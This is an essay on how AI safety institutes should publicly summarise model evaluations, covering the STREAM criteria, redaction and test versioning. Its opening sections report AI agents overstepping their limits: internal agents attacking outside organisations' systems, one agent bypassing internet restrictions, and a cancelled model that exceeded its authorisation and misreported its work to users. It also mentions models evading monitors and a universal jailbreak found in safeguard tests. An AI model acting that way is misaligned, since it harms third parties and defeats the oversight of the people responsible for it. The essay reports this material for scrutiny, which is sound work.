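Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm without being released to the public. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking exercise. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, investigators later found that agents had used similar techniques against systems run by the United Nations and the Australian government. Another agent bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions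 and contacted a public chatbot, and the company then paused training of its most advanced models. The affected organisations hadn't chosen to use these models, and a warning in a system card at launch would have come too late.

OpenAI responded with monitoring software designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. That would be fast enough to catch an attack like those on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took more than five hours, but it might be too slow for an attack on a weakly protected website. The monitor also has to recognise the behaviour as unusual, and OpenAI found in tests that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

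Theft is another risk. Someone who stole an unreleased model's parameters could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and defenders might not know that such a capable model existed. Staff could also misuse a model that has fewer restrictions than the public version. A model that helps with safety research could do that work badly without anyone noticing, which would affect every later model that relied on that work.

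Government institutes have begun to study some of these risks. In April 2026, AISI published a post on testing whether models would sabotage safety research, and in July it published another with early lessons from trying to defeat AI companies' internal monitors. The public cannot learn from either kind of test which unreleased models a company is currently running. Where laws such as California's require developers to assess the risks of internal use, the details go to officials.

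Readers therefore shouldn't assume that the best model on sale is the most capable one in existence. They also can't tell how far ahead the internal models are. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after warning about it, but that doesn't count any time the company had the model before the warning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the Wall Street Journal first reported the decision.

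Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how the model told users about the work it had done. The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up on hard tasks.

The news reports went further, describing more deception than in the previous model, but they give different sources for this claim. Rai attributes it to the Journal's report, while Asianet Newsable writes that Jain told the Journal about it. NDTV Profit credits OpenAI's internal evaluations and adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the cancellation.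 In the remarks quoted directly, Jain describes poor communication with users and doesn't use the word "deception", though "poor communication" may be a milder name for the same behaviour. Rai, NDTV Profit and Asianet Newsable don't say how often the behaviour occurred or in how many tests.

No government seems to have published a test result for GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI's list of posts up to 25 November includes nothing on it, and the American centre appears to have published no report on any named model since July. Neither body is publicly known to have tested it.

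AISI's post on unsanctioned supply-chain attacks doesn't confirm what OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since 3 September. The two are easy to confuse because AISI published its post on 28 September, the same day as the news that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and both stories were about an OpenAI model called Astra that had gone beyond its authorised scope. The version number alone doesn't identify the cancelled model either, since OpenAI cancelled only the Astra model of that generation and did sell GPT-6.1 Sol.

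The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch because of a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how strict the company's standard is, since outsiders have seen neither the standard nor the test results. Asianet Newsable, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

About seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have been developed from the cancelled model, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't settle that. The complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did things nobody had authorised. Zero Energy tested capabilities, so it can't show whether OpenAI fixed that problem before the November launch.

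The cancelled model's hacking ability is easier to guess. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, so a model developed between them could probably have solved it too, though this is only an inference from the other two models' results.

### Reporting without names

An institute that can't name a model can still publish findings about it. AISI's first technical post, in May 2024, covered five leading models without identifying them. AISI tested them on hacking, chemistry, biology, acting as an agent, and resisting jailbreaks.

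If a report gives each model an anonymous label and uses it consistently, readers can still see how much the models differ, and whether the one that knows the most chemistry is also the easiest to jailbreak. But they can't choose a safer product, ask the right company for an explanation, or check the result by running the model themselves.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, went further by pooling results from more than 30 systems. AISI says the report is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and most of its charts show the frontier as a whole. In late 2023, for example, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Readers can see how quickly performance improved without knowing the models' names.

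Pooling also makes a trend less dependent on any one checkpoint. AISI later estimated that, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A statement about every model tested is also useful when the models aren't named. For example, AISI writes that it found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, which is useful information for customers of any of those systems.

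Most other findings lose more. Many of the charts use a "best-so-far" line, which shows the highest score that any model has reached by a given date. An invented example shows what disappears:

| Month | New model's score | Best-so-far line |
|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 30% |
| April | 50% | 50% |
| July | 35% | 50% |
| October | 52% | 52% |

The chart's line shows the best score so far, so it doesn't fall when a new model does worse than the last one. Someone who bought the July model might therefore think it scored 50%, even if it scored lower. The top scores in hacking and biology may also come from different models, in which case a reader who combines the two charts would be imagining a model that doesn't exist.

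This design suits an institute that wants to warn governments about what AI can do, since governments need to prepare for the best model available to an attacker. It is much less useful to a buyer or a regulator. It could also hide a decline in a model's safeguards, which the public has as much reason to know about as a gain in its abilities.

A pooled trend can go out of date while it is still the latest one published. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every eight months, which the Trends Report presented as an upper bound. At that rate, the length grows 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate had shortened to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year, but the public learned of this estimate in May.

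The Trends Report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025, so it doesn't show how models that companies kept internal or cancelled would have changed its findings. Anonymity would be most useful for those models. AISI could, for example, report that an unreleased model had beaten the best public score on one of its ranges. But only a few companies build models that capable, so readers would probably guess the developer, and the company might be less willing to supply its next model early.

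## What a useful public summary would contain

In its April 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview a score of 68.6% on expert hacking tasks, less than three weeks after reporting 73% for the same model. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, so whether it appeared slightly ahead of Mythos Preview or slightly behind depended on which post a reader had seen. A standard summary of one or two pages could prevent most confusion of this kind, and several organisations have already worked out much of what it should contain.

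### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting tests of what models know about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, who work at research groups such as METR and SecureBio, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

The three items on threat relevance are for readers who see a score but can't tell what danger it relates to. Evaluators have to describe the attacker, the kind of weapon and what the model would contribute. They also have to state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In an invented example, a multiple-choice quiz about laboratory problems is much easier than the laboratory work it stands for, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks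 expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill. On a cyber range, by contrast, success is stronger evidence than failure.

Nine criteria cover how evaluators built and marked the test, and readers can easily miss changes to either. In its report on the model o3, for example, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change would have compared the score with results from the multiple-choice version. If a language model marked the answers, the evaluators have to name it, because such graders sometimes favour models from their own family.

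A model can also look harmless because it refused to answer or had poor tools. Under the three criteria on elicitation, evaluators report the model version, which safeguards were active and what they did to get the model's best performance. Testing a model without safeguards doesn't always show its maximum capability. McCaslin and colleagues note that a version with safeguards sometimes scores higher than one without, as happened in two of OpenAI's biology and chemistry tests. Training a model not to refuse may make it slightly worse at other things.

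The three criteria on performance are meant to stop evaluators from picking the most convenient result. They require a margin of error, the number of runs, and either results under other conditions or a statement that no other conditions were tested. The choice between an average and a maximum also matters. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, and the higher figure is more worrying if one good answer is enough to do harm.

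Five criteria cover comparisons. A score "above human average" means little unless readers know which humans took the test, how long they had and whether they could use the internet. Evaluators who have no human comparison must explain why and provide a different comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with its predecessors can hide a dangerous level of ability, because each step looks small.

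The last five criteria concern the conclusion. To meet them, evaluators state what they concluded, what results would have changed their minds, how much better the model might get in the coming months, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. A company that would have called its model safe whatever the scores will find it hard to say what results would have changed its mind.

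A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report good enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. A two-page summary cannot do this, so it needs a technical annex. The summary itself should give ordinary readers the facts that affect how to interpret the headline number.

### Agreement and gaps in the official guidance

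In January 2026 the American centre released a draft guide called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as mainly for technical staff, with three parts on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that draft. The Network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, so its document is the closest there is to an international position.

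The Network and STREAM both recommend that evaluators record the exact model version, whether safeguards were on, any attempts to bypass them, the number of attempts at each task and the uncertainty of the result. Both also recommend checking automated graders against human ones. The Network also recommends recording which company ran the model for the evaluators, because two providers may serve the same model with different capabilities.

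The Network also wants evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final score. On a suite of 95 tasks, like the one AISI used for GPT-5.5, that would be 19 to 28 tasks. Critics would have less reason to say that the testers had fitted their methods to the tasks, but the score's margin of error would be about twice as wide. A small institute might reasonably choose a different split.

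One of its best ideas, *preregistration*, appears only in the glossary. The Network defines it as approving both the experiments and a draft of the report before work on the model starts. An institute that preregistered would find it harder to leave out an awkward result later, and would save time when a developer allows only a few days for testing.

The guidance is thinnest for the tests that get the most attention. The Network leaves out safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. For AI agents, it mostly refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft. STREAM's first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, although STREAM suggests it would be easy to extend to hacking.

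Average scores can also hide how reliable a model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed the centre to research on the reliability of AI agents. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and another solves every task half the time. Both score 50%, but an attacker who can try repeatedly could eventually solve every task with the second model and only half of them with the first.

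Neither STREAM nor the Network's document requires evaluators to say who approved a report for publication or to print the developer's comments. Public readers need both, because a company or a minister may have influenced the report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by Network members, sets a broader goal of giving people enough information to understand results, trust them and use them responsibly.

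### The thirteen items

The summary should start with the exact model version and its release status, such as "GPT-5.5, snapshot of 10 April, not yet on sale" rather than just "GPT-5.5". It should then say who had access, when, and for how long, so that readers can give less weight to a three-day test that found no problems. The institute should also state whether safeguards were on or off for each test, since this may vary within one report.

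A useful summary would describe the threat in a sentence that includes an attacker, such as "someone who already has a foothold in a small company's network and leaves the model to work alone". It would then describe the tasks and the human comparison, including whether anyone measured the human times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for those, so its statements about day-long tasks are the least certain.

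A useful summary would give the result, its uncertainty, the number of attempts and the budget on one line. For GPT-5.5's range result, that line might read, "2 of 10 attempts succeeded (95% interval 3% to 56%), with up to 100 million tokens each." Directly below, the summary would list known faults, such as broken tasks, cheating that reviewers found and equipment that failed, with their likely effect on the score.

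The summary would next state what the result supports and what it doesn't, at about equal length. AISI's wording for Mythos Preview is a good example. AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking weakly defended networks once inside, which gave readers a minimum capability, a type of target and the attack's starting point in one sentence.

The remaining items are about the report itself. The institute should list the kinds of information it withheld and why. It should print the developer's comments separately from its own findings and mention any wording it changed at the developer's request. It should name everyone who paid for the work, including contractors who also work for the developer, and the official who approved publication. Finally, it should include the date and a list of corrections that keeps the old figures next to the new ones. OpenAI's change log for the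 Astra system card left the old figures out.

### The GPT-5.5 report

AISI had published its GPT-5.5 report by 30 April 2026, when Willison (2026) linked to it and noted that the model, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. Most people learn about such reports from news summaries, so the table shows what one summary included, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's full post may contain some of the information the table marks as partial or absent.

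| Item | Mark | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and release status | Partial | The model's name, and that ordinary users may not get what AISI tested |
| Who had access, when and for how long | Absent | – |
| Safeguards on or off | Partial | AISI tested them separately; nothing on whether they were on in the hacking tests |
| Threat | Partial | An intrusion into a company network, but not by whom |
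| Tasks and human comparison | Partial | 95 tasks at four levels and a 32-step range, with no human times |
| Budget and attempts | Partial | Ten attempts at the range, with no token budget |
| Results with uncertainty | Partial | Scores for four models, with no margin of error |
| Known faults | Partial | A configuration problem in the safeguard test; nothing on cheating |
| What the result supports | Present | The ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for alerts |
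| What AISI withheld, and why | Absent | – |
| Developer's comments | Absent | – |
| Who funded and approved the report | Absent | – |
| Date and corrections | Partial | Public by 30 April; AISI later gave a different range result without explanation |

Readers could fill some of the gaps from AISI's earlier post on Mythos Preview, which gives a token budget and a human completion time for the same range. But they would have to assume that AISI hadn't changed its settings. This is why McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the report itself.

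A useful summary discloses problems that limited the testing. In the safeguard test, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Without that last detail, most readers would have assumed that OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

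### Two scores for one model

Neither AISI's April post on Mythos Preview, its May post on the pace of progress, nor Digital Watch explains why the model has two scores on expert tasks. The four models in the GPT-5.5 report scored 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6%, which match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts. That would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, the same number of attempts AISI used for Mythos Preview, though 37 tasks would also fit. If both reports used 21 tasks, 73% would be 77 successes, and 68.6% would be five fewer. A single task that the model always solved in one test and never in the other could account for that difference.

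Many ordinary changes could have that effect. AISI may have replaced or repaired a task, changed the token budget, or disallowed successes that involved cheating. It may also have run the model again and got a slightly worse result by chance. The newer checkpoint is a less likely explanation, because AISI found it stronger than the older one.

On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview was three attempts in 105. A gap that small is no evidence that either model is better, so the headline of The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* is more accurate than the article's statement that GPT-5.5 "even edged out" Anthropic's model on these tasks.

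GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 attempts in the April report to 3 of 10 in May. AISI's May post doesn't mention the earlier figure. AISI calls the model GPT-5.5 in that post, but The Decoder printed AISI's chart with a caption that used the name "GPT-5.5-Cyber". If the caption is right, the two results may belong to different versions. Or AISI may have made ten new attempts with the same version. A different count would then be likely, because a model with a true success rate of 25% gets different counts in two sets of ten attempts about four times in five.

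Version numbers for the tests would have settled part of this. The Network recommends three-part numbers like those used for software. The first part goes up when evaluators significantly change the design, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. Suppose AISI had labelled its expert tasks 2.0.0 in the Mythos Preview post and 2.1.0 in the GPT-5.5 report, noting that it had replaced one task. Readers would have known not to compare GPT-5.5's 71.4% with the earlier 73%. If both posts had carried the same number, readers could have ruled out a change in the tasks and suspected the model version, the budget or chance.

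AISI's suite had 95 tasks in the GPT-5.5 report and 96 in AISI's July comparison of open-weight models, so a useful summary would include the suite's version number. Adding it would take almost no effort and would not reveal anything about the tasks.

The summary needs to identify the model as well as give the result, because the result alone doesn't show which model was tested. It also needs to label each set of attempts. If AISI had written "ten new attempts, same version" next to the May result, readers could have combined the two sets. Together they have five successes in 20 attempts, with a 95% interval of 9% to 49%, which is a better estimate than either set gives alone.

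### Redacting without misleading

AISI's result for Mythos Preview on expert tasks can be written at three levels of detail:

- Full: "The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks in 73% of attempts, averaged over five attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each."
- As published, more or less: "Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025."
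- Redacted: "Mythos Preview solves expert-level tasks more often than not. We are withholding the exact score for security reasons."

All three give readers a similar picture, in decreasing detail. "Mythos Preview fails some expert-level tasks" is also true and reveals even less, but it would lead readers to imagine a much weaker model. A fair test of a redacted sentence is whether someone who later saw the full version would have to reverse their conclusion or only make it more precise.

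A public summary should above all keep the details that limit a conclusion. If AISI had reported Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower without adding that it got stuck in the ordinary IT section, many readers would have concluded that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When such a detail is too sensitive to publish, the institute should also withhold the result that depends on it.

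McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact a test question so that readers can see how demanding the test is without learning how to do what it describes. Their invented example is a request for a protocol to make a pathogen more dangerous. They black out the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but tell readers that four steps of about 600 words are missing and that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test.

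Readers still have to trust whoever did the redacting. STREAM deals with this by letting a company leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishes that body's statement. AISI can't be the independent body for its own reports. Another country's institute could check them, but the American requests in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI suggest that governments won't always allow it. In Britain, a parliamentary committee that can see secret material might be more dependable.

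### Objections

Most of the thirteen items describe the test rather than the attack, so they are of little use to a criminal. The token budget is a partial exception because an attacker could use it to judge how long to persist, but anyone with the model could discover that by trying. The concern that a more detailed summary could help attackers is much stronger in biology, where even a score can be sensitive.

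Announcing that a result has been withheld can also reveal what it was. If an institute withholds scores only when they are alarming, readers can infer that any withheld score is alarming. The institute can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of result it will never publish, and withholding those even when they are reassuring. The public would miss some good news, but the institute could safely disclose that it had withheld a result.

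Developers might also use the summary to train their models for the test. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, is designed to prevent such training by testing models on data that their developers haven't seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Defense One (2026) reports that developers get common metrics and scoring, but that NIST doesn't intend the data for training. An institute can likewise describe the number and type of its tasks while keeping the tasks themselves private. If it prints a sample question, it can use one that it has retired.

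This doesn't fully answer the objection, because developers can still train on similar exercises, and AISI can't hide the type of network it uses without also hiding which threat it tested. All evaluators can do is keep building new tests, and readers could at least tell from the version numbers when they had done so.

Staff time is the most practical worry, especially for the American centre, which has about thirty employees. But nearly everything in the summary is already in the logs of a properly run test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough, and they supply a three-page template. The main expense is new human comparisons. They give an example in which 15 experts work eight hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of $24,000 before bonuses. For the summary, however, an institute would only have to report the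 comparison it has, or say that it has none.

Getting approval may take longer than writing the summary, since lawyers, security officials and the developer may all want to read each new line. AISI reported on Mythos Preview in six days, and adding a summary would not be worth it if the report then took six weeks. The Network does not say what evaluators with few resources should do first. A sensible minimum would be the model version, the state of the safeguards, the budget and number of attempts, the limits of the result and a list of what was withheld, because a mistake about any of these can reverse a reader's conclusion. The institute could publish those immediately and add the rest later under a new date.

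The hardest objection to answer is that people will misread the summary anyway. They already misread existing reports. News stories, for example, presented GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy as if it were typical. An institute can make this less likely by putting the main limit in the same sentence as the result, so that a journalist quoting the result would have to cut the limit deliberately. It can't do much about readers who take a completed form as certification that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can fully meet their standard even if the tests behind it are badly flawed.

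They also checked their standard only on people who would apply it, five of whom graded two companies' reports. They didn't test whether members of the public would understand a government summary better than an ordinary post, but an institute could do so cheaply. It could give one group of readers AISI's GPT-5.5 report and another group the thirteen items, then ask both whether the model could break into their employer's network from outside. The right answer is that AISI's test doesn't show whether it could, because the model started with access.
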